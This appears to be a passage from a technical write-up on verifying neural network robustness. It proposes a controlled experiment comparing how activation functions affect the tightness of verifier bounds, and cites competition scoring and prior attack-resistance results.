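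The rules give developers a strong reason to be careful with new activation functions. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10, so an unsound line for one function could cancel the gains from many tighter lines. ACT, which came tenth in 2026, guards against this by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the results stay within its bounds.

### A controlled comparison

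To isolate the effect of shape, an experiment would have to fix or measure the other causes of loose bounds. It could start by matching the network's architecture and the widths of its pre-activation intervals, but equal widths can be misleading. For example, the same network has intervals twice as wide when written with sigmoids as when written with tanh.

It is better to compare each neuron's gap multiplied by the size of its coefficient in back-substitution. Rescaling a function changes these two factors in opposite ways, so their product stays the same. Tang proved that if the upper and lower lines are parallel, the sum of these products limits the total error in the bound. Suppose a neuron has an interval of width 1, a constant second derivative of 0.5 and a coefficient of 2. Its gap is 1²·0.5/8 = 0.0625, so it contributes 0.125. A second neuron with the same second derivative, half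 the width and a coefficient of 8 also contributes 0.125. The factors show that the first neuron loosens the bound because of its wide interval and the second because of its large coefficient.

The experiment itself could work as follows:

1. **Train several networks for each activation function**, with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. If the number of verified images typically varied by 10 from one training run to another, the average of ten runs would still have a standard error of about 3.
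2. **Compare networks of similar accuracy**, so that a function can't do well merely because its network learned less, as may have happened with LogLog on CIFAR-10.
3. **Bound every function as a whole**, first with least-area lines and then with adjusted slopes.
4. **Use several perturbation sizes on each network.** If the perturbation is very small, the verifier proves almost everything, and if it is large, almost nothing. Neither result separates the functions.
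5. **Record the interval widths, gaps and coefficients in every layer**, not just the number of verified images.

The comparison should also cover networks trained to be verifiable, because training can greatly change the result for the same activation function, as it did in the curvature experiments of Entesari and colleagues. An activation function that does badly after ordinary training might do well if training also penalises loose bounds, since the network could learn smaller weights or keep its pre-activations where the curve is nearly straight.

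Yu and colleagues measured resistance to attacks, which does not show whether a verifier can prove a network robust. Paulsen and Wang mention earlier work on a related question, in which Swish reduced overfitting in adversarial training, where a network learns from attacked inputs. In Kern and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack failed on 56 images for LiSHT and 61 for Swish, which are the most that could be verified. SLiR verified none of the LiSHT images and 23 of the Swish images.
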